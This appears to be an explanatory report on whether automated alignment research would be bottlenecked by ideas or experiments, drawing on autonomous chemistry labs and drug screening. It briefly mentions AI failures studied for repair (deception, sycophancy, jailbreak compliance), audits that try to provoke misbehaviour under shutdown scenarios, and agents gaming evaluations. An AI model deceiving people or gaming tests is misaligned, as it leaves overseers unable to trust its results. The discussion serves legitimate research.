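# Would automated alignment research be limited by experiments or by ideas?

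## What would it mean for experiments, rather than ideas, to be the limit?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on checking that they do. Some of it is theoretical work on what an aligned system would be and how anyone could recognise one. A large part is experimental and looks much like other machine learning research. A researcher changes something about a trained model's training or situation and measures whether its behaviour improves.

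Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner treated it as one of ten failures to repair, along with others such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). For each failure, they picked a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. A candidate repair is a program that trains this model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip. A separate evaluator then scores the result on three to five benchmarks for that failure, and disqualifies it if the model has become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. One more benchmark is hidden from the repair's designer, to expose methods that only fit the visible tests.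 AI agents designed the repairs in this study, but the experiment would look the same if a person designed them.

Other experiments simulate a situation that does not exist yet. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studies a small-scale version of that problem. A weak model with half a billion parameters stands in for the human, and a strong model with four billion stands in for the more capable system. The weak model labels training examples, for instance by marking which of two chat replies is better, and gets some of them wrong. The strong model is then trained on those labels. Its score, the "performance gap recovered", is 0 if it does no better than the weak model and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. As a made-up example, suppose the weak model is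 right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the strong model is right 75% of the time after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered three quarters of the gap, and its score is 0.75. Each training run takes under two hours.

An audit needs no training. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's first programme to automate alignment research and later moved to Anthropic, describes the procedure in *Alignment is not solved*. One model, the auditor, receives a scenario such as an imminent shutdown and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate model then reads the transcript and scores it. Leike calls this the best measure of alignment to date, though a very imperfect one.

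### The plan to automate the work

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. The plan to build one goes back to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI gave a new team four years and 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work out how to align superintelligent AI. The team was to start by building a "roughly human-level" automated researcher.

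The case for the plan is mostly about time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI labour helps build more capable systems faster while safety work still depends on people, those people will probably run out of time. Carlsmith also thinks the target is easier than it sounds, because it is enough, at first, to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Anyone able to align a superintelligence directly could also build this AI.

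OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by September 2026 the company had systems that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment, by March 2028.

### The research loop and where it might stick

Each experiment is one turn of a four-step research loop, and the conclusion from it shapes the next idea. First, a researcher proposes an idea, for example that training a model on conversations in which it politely holds its ground will make it less sycophantic. The researcher then writes the code, prepares the data and trains the model. The third step is to measure the outcome on benchmarks. Finally, the researcher has to judge what the scores mean, because a model that has learned to contradict everybody might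 also do well on a test of sycophancy.

A bottleneck is the step or input that would speed up the whole loop most if it were expanded, while expanding the others would add little. There are four main candidates.

"Ideas" here means all the thinking in research, including choosing a direction, inventing a method, and working out why a run failed. Wen and colleagues say that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. They lack hours of skilled thought, which AI agents can supply in bulk. People who agree that thinking is the limit can still disagree about whether agents can also supply the rarer sort of insight.

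Compute, meaning chips and time on them, is the limit on experiments that people mention most often when discussing AI research in general. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much thinking in total. The first takeaway was that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck. The interviews were about making AI more capable, so they apply to alignment only to the extent that alignment experiments need similar amounts of compute.

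Cycle time is how long one experiment takes from start to result, regardless of how many run in parallel. Training for only half an hour keeps the cycle short but limits what a researcher can find out. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of the ten-failures study, notes that the study did not test whether its repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. Finding out would require doing that training and waiting for it to finish.

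Then there is evaluation, the ability to tell whether a result is right. Wen and colleagues think the key bottleneck is already moving there, from proposing and executing ideas to designing tests that agents can optimise against without gaming them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, goes further and leaves the design of metrics out of experimental research altogether, on the ground that it is often the hardest part and has more in common with theory, where there is little checkable signal of progress. (A fifth answer, that the real obstacle is institutional, comes from the position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*.)

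### Faster, more, or better

"Experiments are the limit" can mean several things, and people in the dispute often conflate them. Throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time, can rise a great deal while cycle time stays the same.

In Chen and colleagues' set-up, five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. At 30 minutes of training per attempt, one agent could make at most 96 attempts, and in practice far fewer, because it also had to read, write code and wait for scores. Five more agents would have doubled the number of attempts made in that time, but each attempt would have taken just as long.

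Slow experiments are a serious limit when each one depends on the last, but not when they are independent and can run in parallel. If a project needs 20 experiments in sequence, half-hour runs take ten hours in total and two-week runs take 40 weeks. A thousand extra agents cannot reduce that time unless they find a way to skip steps or shorten the runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of parallel agents could "in principle" compress months of human research into hours, but this claim about throughput holds only for work that splits up well. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the general point that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that they can divide research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and usefully recombine the results.

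Predictive validity is how well a proxy test ranks candidates in the order that the outcome that matters would rank them. Researchers usually give it as a correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is as good as measuring the outcome itself. For a repair to sycophancy, the proxy test is a benchmark, and the outcome that matters is how the model treats people once they are using it. The ten-failures paper describes its evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. If the proxies are poor, a lab can double its throughput and halve its cycle time and still pick the wrong repairs.

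Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how fast experiments run, how many can run at once and how quickly results come back. It also assumes that the results mean what they seem to mean, which is reasonable when the goal is faster code but a much less safe assumption when the goal is an honest model.

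### Amdahl's law

A simple formula shows how much a partial speed-up is worth. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it in 1967, about computers that could speed up only part of a program. If a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

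Suppose an alignment project takes 100 days. Coming up with ideas takes 50 days, coding takes 20, running the experiments takes 20, and judging the results takes 10. These numbers are invented, and real projects vary a lot.

| What changes | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas come ten times faster | 55 | 1.8 |
| Ideas are instant | 50 | 2 |
| Ideas and coding are instant | 30 | 3.3 |
| Ideas, coding and judging are instant | 20 | 5 |
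| Ideas and coding are instant, machine runs take half as long | 20 | 5 |

Thinking and coding made up 70% of this project, so removing them entirely makes it only 3.3 times as fast. Machine runs then become the bottleneck. Halving their length would originally have saved 10 days out of 100, making the project about 11% faster. Once thinking and coding take no time, the same improvement saves 10 days out of 30 and makes the project 50% faster.

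How much AI shortens a project by speeding up the thinking depends on the share of the project's time that thinking takes. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies the same law to a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time, and finds that doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. If they took 50% of the time, the same speedup would cut the project's length by about half. So two people who accept the law and agree about how good AI will be at thinking can still make very different forecasts because they picture different projects.

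AI companies report some evidence of the effect. Citing Amdahl's law, Anthropic says that once AI was writing most of its code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck, and staff had many more ideas and initiatives than the company could pursue. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and says that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Both accounts concern AI development in general, and neither gives figures for the shares.

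The law can also understate the speedup, because it assumes that a project needs the same experiments even when thinking is plentiful. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better without a prescribed workflow, partly because they then designed quick, small experiments to test a hypothesis and committed to full training only once the premise held up. Thinking can replace some machine time in this way, so if there is enough of it, the 20 days of machine runs are not fixed. The table's assumption of "instant" judging is generous, though, and the formula counts a project as finished once somebody reaches a verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct.

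### Why forecasts turn on the answer

If thinking is the limit, alignment research should speed up more or less automatically as AI improves, and most of it could happen late. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* says some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, and it argues against the assumption behind that view. At a hundred times today's pace, twelve months would produce a century of present-day research. At 3.3 times, the speedup in the invented project, they would produce 40 months of it, and at 5 times, five years. A developer with enough compute could run many projects in parallel that year, but a long chain of dependent experiments would still take as long as its machine runs take.

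If something other than ideas is the limit, much of the work has to start before the fast period does. This includes setting aside compute, beginning the slow experiments and building the tests that agents will later optimise against. Cotton-Barratt draws a version of this conclusion. He thinks it is now more urgent to specify better metrics for agents to aim at, because experimental alignment work is likely to be automated before conceptual work.

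How bad a slow pace would be also depends on the pace of capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. A compute shortage would slow both alignment and capabilities research, which would at least give alignment researchers more calendar time, provided they got their share of the chips. Difficulty evaluating results would slow alignment research more. Carlsmith expects it to slow the automation of capabilities research somewhat too, but much of that research can be judged by whether a clear metric improved, while parts of alignment can be tested only by people thinking hard about the answer. If evaluation is the limit, AI could keep getting more capable at close to full speed while alignment research fell behind.

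## What did autonomous chemistry and materials labs speed up, and what did they not?

Chemists and materials scientists have already automated most of the research loop. In an autonomous lab, also called a self-driving lab, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, often around the clock. One of the best known is A-Lab, which the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder runs in Berkeley, California.

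*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 "novel" compounds out of the 58 it attempted, in 17 days of continuous operation. Outside chemists examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new compounds. The paper has since been corrected, and its title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". The argument is about the last step of the process, in which a person or a program has to identify what the experiment made. Hardly anybody disputes that the robots worked.

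### From a predicted crystal to a powder

A-Lab makes inorganic powders, mostly oxides and phosphates, by mixing solid ingredients and baking them. Computers predict stable crystals much faster than anyone can make them, so the lab has plenty of candidates.

The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal properties. They looked for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, but that were missing from the main catalogue of known crystal structures. Stable here means that a compound cannot lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. They then removed radioactive, toxic and very rare elements and checked two more sources for known compositions, which left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 should survive in air, and the team chose those whose ingredients were easy to get.

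For each target, a model proposes up to five recipes. It has learned from 33,343 published procedures which ingredients chemists use for which materials, so it starts with the most common ingredients and then adapts recipes for similar compounds. In an example from Szymanski and colleagues' supplement, the software planned a magnesium nickel phosphate by copying the recipe for a similar barium magnesium phosphate and replacing the barium ingredient with nickel oxide. A second model chooses the temperature, in this case 900 °C.

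Robots then weigh out the powders, mix them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes, and dry the slurry. They load it into one of four furnaces, each holding up to eight samples. The furnace warms slowly to 300 °C, then faster to the chosen temperature, and stays there for four hours. For a 900 °C recipe, the sample spends about seven hours in the furnace before it begins to cool. Another robot arm grinds the product and puts it into an X-ray machine for an eight-minute scan.

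The scan uses X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a powder produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. A neural network compares this pattern with simulated ones to identify which compounds are probably present. Another program then uses Rietveld refinement to estimate how much of each compound the powder contains, adjusting a model of the sample until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. If the target makes up more than half of the powder, A-Lab counts the synthesis as a success and moves on to the next target.

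If it does not, an algorithm chooses the next recipe. It assumes that solids react two at a time and tries to avoid intermediates that would release little energy in turning into the target. For the compound CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first four recipes produced melted, glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C, they all stopped at the same two phosphates. The algorithm suggested two new combinations of ingredients, and one of them formed a different intermediate that still had plenty of energy to release. At 1,000 °C, this combination gave the target with a yield of 75%. The algorithm also records the reactions already observed and skips recipes that would only repeat them, which can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%.

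This kind of learning contributed less to the total than the recipes based on published literature, which produced 30 of the 36 materials in the corrected count. The algorithm improved the yield for only nine targets. Most of A-Lab's speed came from trying many sensible recipes, about 21 a day. A-Lab raised throughput a lot, but each batch still spent most of a working day in the furnace.

A-Lab was also fast partly because it held samples at temperature for only four hours and did not regrind them. Szymanski and colleagues note that four hours is short, and that longer heating, with regrinding in between, could give purer products. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make. Chemists routinely deal with slow reactions by regrinding the powder or heating it at a higher temperature or for longer, but A-Lab's algorithm could not choose these steps. When team members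 did this by hand, they obtained two more targets.

### What the critics found

Soon after the paper came out, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised "very serious problems" with the analysis on X, as Chemistry World (2024) reported. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then suggested they do a more complete analysis together, which became *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

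The critics examined 43 compounds, the original 41 plus the two that people had finished by hand. A-Lab's team had classed 36 of these as full successes, with the target making up more than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36, and several compounds had more than one:

- In 18 cases, the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one so badly, often missing strong peaks, that it could not show what was in the sample.
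- In 24 cases, the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and nothing in the data showed that the sample was ordered.
- In 8 cases, the structure that the team fitted to the data was not the one it had predicted.
- In 3 cases, A-Lab had identified the compound correctly, but other chemists had already reported it.

In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same positions more or less at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides form a mixed crystal. The standard calculations cannot represent a position that is half magnesium and half nickel, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear in the database as an ordered compound that nobody has made. Leeman and colleagues think this explains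 two thirds of the claimed successes.

The ordered crystal that the database predicts for Mg₃NiO₄ would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern does not have one. The pattern matches a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for many years. Five other compounds, all containing lead and antimony, were very likely disordered materials that another group had described in 1985 and 1986.

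For some of these lead compounds, even an expert could hardly have used X-ray diffraction to tell whether the structure was ordered or disordered. Tin and indium scatter X-rays almost exactly as antimony does, so the two versions give nearly the same pattern. A chemist would need another technique to support a claim that the compound was ordered.

Leeman and colleagues also concluded that automated Rietveld refinement is not yet reliable. Szymanski and colleagues reported that they trained A-Lab's refinement program on eight X-ray patterns from samples of a single compound and tested it on three mixtures of two compounds. The A-Lab targets, however, contained 33 different elements, and many of the products were messy mixtures. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the program worked at a "completely novice human level".

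The reasoning also had a problem, because showing that a target could explain an X-ray pattern is weak evidence for a new material if a mixture of known materials could explain it equally well. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new compound has to try to rule out the known ones, including leftover ingredients.

The only full success in which they found none of the four errors was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that A-Lab made by changing its route. After the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, mineralogists reported the compound as a natural mineral, crocobelonite. This weakens the claim that the compound was new but supports the prediction, since the compound does exist.

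### What the correction changed

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in a 2026 *Author Correction* in Nature. They went through the X-ray patterns again by hand. This new analysis, which reviewers assessed, confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and was inconclusive for the other four. They also removed one compound, which had been in the training data by mistake.

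| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36, plus 4 inconclusive |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |
| Meaning of "new" | "novel" compounds | new to the platform |

(The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same set as the 36 full successes that the critics examined, which included the two that people had finished by hand.)

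Szymanski and colleagues say that readers misinterpreted their claims of novelty, and that they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original text, in which they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected supplement has a long table of earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions.

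The corrected paper also states that a synthesis succeeds if it forms either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Under that definition, the critics' most common objection no longer counts against a claim of successful synthesis, though it still counts against a claim of discovery. A-Lab can count a disordered powder as a success while Leeman and colleagues classify it as an already known compound, and both can be right about what the powder is.

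Both sides conceded some points. Leeman and colleagues were impressed that robots could do the laborious steps, that AI could suggest reasonable recipes and that the whole cycle could run without people. They did not claim that their fits were definitive, since they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs. Ceder had written in December 2023 that a human could certainly do a better refinement, and that the aim was to show what an autonomous lab could achieve. The corrected paper adds that many samples contain prominent by-products, and that the automated analysis may not conclusively identify what is in a mixture, although it usually identifies the main component correctly.

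The critics have mostly won the argument over novelty, but the two sides still dispute whether the powders contained the targets. The authors say that in each of the 36 confirmed cases, they could fit the X-ray diffraction pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues had found that known compounds, or more often mixtures of them, matched many of the patterns better. The authors probably have the stronger case on this narrower question, because they had the original measurements and did their re-analysis after the critique. But they relied on X-ray diffraction alone, which cannot distinguish the ordered and disordered versions of some of these compounds.

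A-Lab ran the experiments in 17 days, but publishing an agreed correction to the account of what they had produced took more than two years.

### Fewer experiments, or faster ones

A lab can also save time by choosing better experiments. Researchers measure this with the acceleration factor, which compares the lab's algorithm with some reference strategy, such as picking experiments at random:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference strategy needs / experiments the algorithm needs

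If random sampling takes 60 experiments to find a good enough catalyst and the algorithm takes 10 to find an equally good one, the acceleration factor is 6. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published acceleration factors and found a median of 6, with a range from 1.3 to 100.

Much of that spread comes from differences in the problem and in the reference strategy. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated search for good thin metal films, with random sampling as the reference. One of the factors of 1.3 comes from a search for the best synthesis temperature, in which human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. Random sampling is by far the most common reference in the review, but few chemists work that way, so the median of 6 probably overstates the gain over a competent person.

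People do worse when they have more variables to set. Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest in which an algorithm competed with 50 expert chemists to find the best conditions for a reaction, with ten variables to set. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth experiment the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

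Published speedup factors may also be slightly too high. The review found 111 studies of self-driving labs, and only about 40% of them tried to benchmark performance. Those that did often left out the experiments needed to build the lab and choose the range of conditions to search.

A faster robot does not change the acceleration factor, because the factor is based on the number of experiments, not the time they take. An algorithm that needs fewer experiments can even take longer to finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each experiment takes a day and the robots can run 20 at once. Random sampling needs 60 experiments, which take three days. The algorithm needs only 10, but if it has to see each result before choosing the next experiment, it takes ten days, a week longer than random sampling. In practice, labs compromise by letting the algorithm choose a batch at a time, which gives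 it fewer chances to learn from results.

Choosing experiments cleverly also matters less in a long campaign. Adesiji and colleagues compared the best result from chosen experiments with the best result from the same number of random ones. They found that the advantage usually peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks. Once a lab has tried most of the possibilities, the order makes little difference.

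The acceleration factor also doesn't show whether the measurement is valid. It is based on how soon the measured value reaches a threshold, so it would be just as high if the instrument were measuring the wrong thing.

### 36,000 reactions in six rounds

In the most prominent recent example with a language model, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated lab that scientists can operate remotely. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without growing living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system designed, ran and interpreted the experiments, and generated new hypotheses from the results. It cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the previous state of the art and produced 27% more protein per litre.

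OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and autonomous labs as a way to remove it. The system tested more than 36,000 different reactions in six rounds, or roughly 6,000 per round. R&D World reports that the project took six months, which is about a month per round, though some of that time may have gone into setting up the system. The system therefore had high throughput but gave the model few chances to adjust its approach in response to new data.

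The task also suited automation unusually well. The protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein, a standard benchmark that glows, and the goals were amounts and costs, so nobody had to argue about whether the product was a new substance. However, the 40% figure compares the final recipe with a published benchmark and doesn't measure how efficiently GPT-5 searched. Getting an acceleration factor would require running another strategy on the same problem and counting the reactions it needed.

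The quality of the final recipe is also hard to judge. According to R&D World, the cost fell to $422 per gram. *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* describes a search over 1,231 reaction combinations that reached about $60 of reagents per gram of the same protein, or $39 with a better oxygen supply. The two figures may not be comparable, because the $422 covers all the components of the reaction and the $60 covers only the reagents. Still, the smaller search used about a thirtieth as many reactions, which is a reason to be careful about measuring progress by the number of reactions.

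### When the robots stop

According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, A-Lab was running experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher by 2026. The article does not explain how this figure was calculated, and the figure describes the pace of the work, so it is not an acceleration factor. People still set the research direction, decide what to test next and improve the machines.

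People also have to step in when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, because the robots cannot always reset themselves. If this happens at night, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in remotely, look through the lab's cameras and try to fix the problem.

Szymanski and colleagues report that over an earlier period of a year and a half, A-Lab processed 2,455 samples, and about 3.9% of its operations had an error. Nearly nine in ten of these errors were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. An error pauses the affected task until a person steps in, but the other stations can carry on. The lab lost about 0.5% of its samples to broken crucibles.

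Those totals average between four and five samples a day, compared with 21 a day during the 17-day run. The supplement does not explain the difference, which may partly reflect maintenance, development work, or periods when nobody had experiments to run. Whatever the reason, a lab's best two weeks are a poor basis for estimating its yearly output.

Ceder thinks that speed has changed how the people in the lab think. Someone who has to wait three months for an answer loses interest, he told Scientific American, whereas people who get rapid answers stay engaged and tend to ask different questions. If he is right, quick experiments improve the supply of ideas as well as testing them. (Andrew Beam of the start-up Lila Sciences argues in the same article that the greatest discoveries are limited by intelligence and not by throughput.)

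The Berkeley team is also trying to learn more from each experiment. Researchers can currently see what goes into the furnace and what comes out, but not the reactions in between. A new furnace system should track those reactions as they happen, so the lab can adapt an experiment while it is running.

### Making the measurement faster

A-Lab's eight-minute scan is quick, even if its results are hard to interpret. In other fields, measurements take so long that faster robots would barely help. In *Navigating the path to autonomy*, Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at the autonomous battery chemistry lab they built at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

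Researchers wanted to find solvents in which a charged molecule for a flow battery (a battery that stores its energy in liquids) would last as long as possible. The obvious test is to make the solution and watch the molecule decay, but the better the solvent, the longer this takes. Their usual method tracks the molecule's unpaired electrons in a carefully sealed tube. It is reliable, but it handles one sample at a time, and 15 combinations had taken four months of instrument time.

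The team tried several replacements. A benchtop nuclear magnetic resonance machine, with a robot to change the tubes, could follow about ten samples at once. But its signals overlapped and shifted in ways that were hard to interpret with software, and a person had to keep checking them. Gas chromatography, which separates the reaction products so that each can be measured, gave clearer results. But it took 15 minutes per sample, and air leaked in through the holes left by the sampling needle. The researchers got round the leaks by preparing fresh batches of vials over 50 days, which they call expensive and wasteful.

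A much cruder measurement finally worked. The charged molecules are strongly coloured, so their colour fades as they decay. Biomedical labs use machines that read the colour of hundreds of tiny wells in a plastic plate, and the team put two of these machines inside a sealed box filled with nitrogen. Throughput rose from about one sample a week with the original method to 768.

Even then, the researchers had to do a good deal of work that no robot could have done. Some battery solvents dissolved the plastic plates, and dew formed on the seals and distorted the readings. In one case a misaligned robot picked up the whole plate. Robertson and colleagues say this sort of development "by hand" has to come before predictive models can be of much use. Their faster method also tracks only a fading colour, which shows how quickly the charged molecule disappears but reveals much less about what it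 turns into than the slower methods did.

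## Why did faster drug screening not produce more drugs?

The battery chemists at Argonne accepted a cruder measurement because it let them test hundreds of times as many samples. Drug companies had made a similar trade on a far larger scale by the mid-1990s, when they adopted high-throughput screening, in which robots test very large numbers of compounds against a biological target.

The target is usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Robots put a little of it into thousands of tiny wells, add a different compound to each, and check for a signal, such as a change in fluorescence, that should appear if the compound acts on the protein. Chemists retest the compounds that give a strong signal, called "hits", and modify the best until they have a "lead", a compound worth developing. If an improved version does well in cells and animals, it can go into trials in people. Phase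 1 mostly tests whether it is safe, Phase 2 tests for signs that it works, and Phase 3 tests it on more patients.

Only about 10% of drug candidates that enter Phase 1 trials win approval, and developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026). *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022) reports that about three quarters of research and development (R&D) spending goes on failures. These candidates looked good in early tests but then failed in people. Cheaper screening could therefore save little money directly. It had to send better candidates into the trials to make drugs much cheaper to develop.

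### Eroom's law

Drug discovery tools improved, and *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites several gains. Combinatorial chemistry, which makes many related compounds from a set of building blocks, increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of screening a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps researchers find new targets, became more than a billion times faster.

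Over the same decades, new drugs became far more expensive to find. From 1950 to 2010, the number of drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of R&D, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. By 2010, the same money bought roughly one-hundredth as many new drugs as in 1950. The drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in a 2012 paper. Eroom is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

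The number of new drugs per year stayed at 20 to 30 until around 2010 while spending kept growing, according to Scannell's essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, though each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies have moved towards rare diseases. The essay describes a modest rise in new drugs per dollar after 2010, but by 2026 Scannell was describing the trend as flat.

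Counting approvals is a crude way to measure success. It gives the same weight to a vaccine that ends a pandemic and a cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life, and approval required much less evidence in 1960 than it does today. But profits per dollar of R&D have also fallen since about 2000, and a hundredfold change is too large to explain by the way people count.

The decline began decades before high-throughput screening, so screening cannot have started it. The question is why such large improvements in the tools failed to reverse it.

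### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026), Scannell said these were broadly correct for the years up to 2010.

The "better than the Beatles" problem is that every new drug has to compete with a growing number of good, cheap older ones. Once a patent runs out, other firms can sell the same drug as a generic, often for about a tenth of the price. Generics have grown from around a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. The "cautious regulator" problem is that regulators tend to tighten the rules after each drug scandal and rarely loosen them again. Scannell would now rename it, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what society expects. "Throw money at it" is the habit of adding people and money in response to problems, which the industry could afford while its returns were high.

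These factors are unrelated to screening and would have made drugs more expensive even if chemists had kept testing compounds by hand.

Only the "basic research–brute force bias" concerns screening. It is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and large-scale screening improve the odds that a compound will be safe and effective in people. Those odds did not improve over about fifty years, even though both methods became vastly more powerful.

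Researchers have not settled how much of the fall each cause explains. The OECD essay calls the accumulation of cheap generics arguably the most important cause, so even Scannell, the best-known critic of brute-force screening, does not consider screening the main cause. The causes also interact. Companies have little reason to work on diseases that generics already treat well, so they move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory tests are much worse at predicting what will help patients.

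### What screening is good at

People who run screens can fairly reply that screens are meant to find starting points, and usually do. *Badapple* (Yang, Ursu and colleagues, 2016) says that screening campaigns usually produce leads if the collection of compounds is well designed. The campaigns also show chemists how changes to a molecule's structure affect what it does. In one US government programme, ten academic centres ran about 2,500 tests on more than 400,000 compounds. The tests produced 248 "chemical probes", compounds that biologists can use to study what a protein does in the body.

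Yang and colleagues also accept that throughput alone failed to improve productivity. One problem is that some compounds give a signal in many tests, whatever the target. They may react with almost anything, clump together, or fluoresce by themselves. When Yang and colleagues sorted the government programme's compounds by scaffold, the core structure that related compounds share, they found that 1.4% of the scaffolds accounted for half of all positive results. Some of these results are real, since certain structures bind to many proteins, but a compound that acts on many proteins is usually a poor basis for a drug. A team can follow up only a limited number of hits, so each unsuitable compound it pursues takes the place of a better one.

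A lead is still many steps away from an approved drug, so screening can reliably produce leads even if more screening does not produce more drugs.

### Two searches for antibiotics

In the early 1930s, Gerhard Domagk searched for cures for bacterial infections by testing dyes, probably no more than several hundred, on bacterial cultures and infected mice. In 1932, he found one that protected the mice even though it did nothing to the bacteria in culture. The body converts it into its active form, so he would have rejected it if he had not tested it on animals. Chemists refined it into Prontosil, the first of the sulfa drugs.

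By 1995, companies had switched to using genetic data to find proteins that bacteria need to survive and that have no close equivalent in people, and then screening compounds against those proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 of these screening campaigns, each with up to 500,000 compounds. The campaigns produced 16 hits and five leads, but no broad-spectrum antibiotic worth testing in people. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens against 60 targets, and none of the screens led to a credible candidate.

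*Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) argues that Domagk had a better test. A compound can stick firmly to an isolated protein and still be useless against a living bacterium, which has barriers to keep it out and pumps to remove it. To cure an infected mouse, a compound must survive in the body, get into the bacteria and disable them without killing the mouse.

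Other explanations are possible. The collections that companies screened in the 1990s were short of the kinds of compounds that make good antibiotics, and a broad-spectrum drug is harder to find than one that kills only a few species. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk had an even smaller range of compounds to work with, and that the industry found many broad-spectrum drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s using tests much like his.

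The easy antibiotics may also have all been found by 1995. Scannell and Bosley are wary of this "low-hanging fruit" explanation in general, because people who use it tend to judge how hard a drug was to find by how much it cost to find, which makes the argument circular. They also think it underrates how hard the early discoveries were. Still, one comparison between two periods can't rule it out.

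### The value of a better test

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to find out how much the quality of a test matters. In the model, each candidate has a score Y on a test that researchers can run now, and a reference value R that a later, more definitive test would show. For a drug, the ultimate reference value is how well it works in patients. Y could be how strongly a compound binds to a protein, how well infected mice recover, or an experienced chemist's gut feeling. For a repair to an AI model, Y could be a benchmark score.

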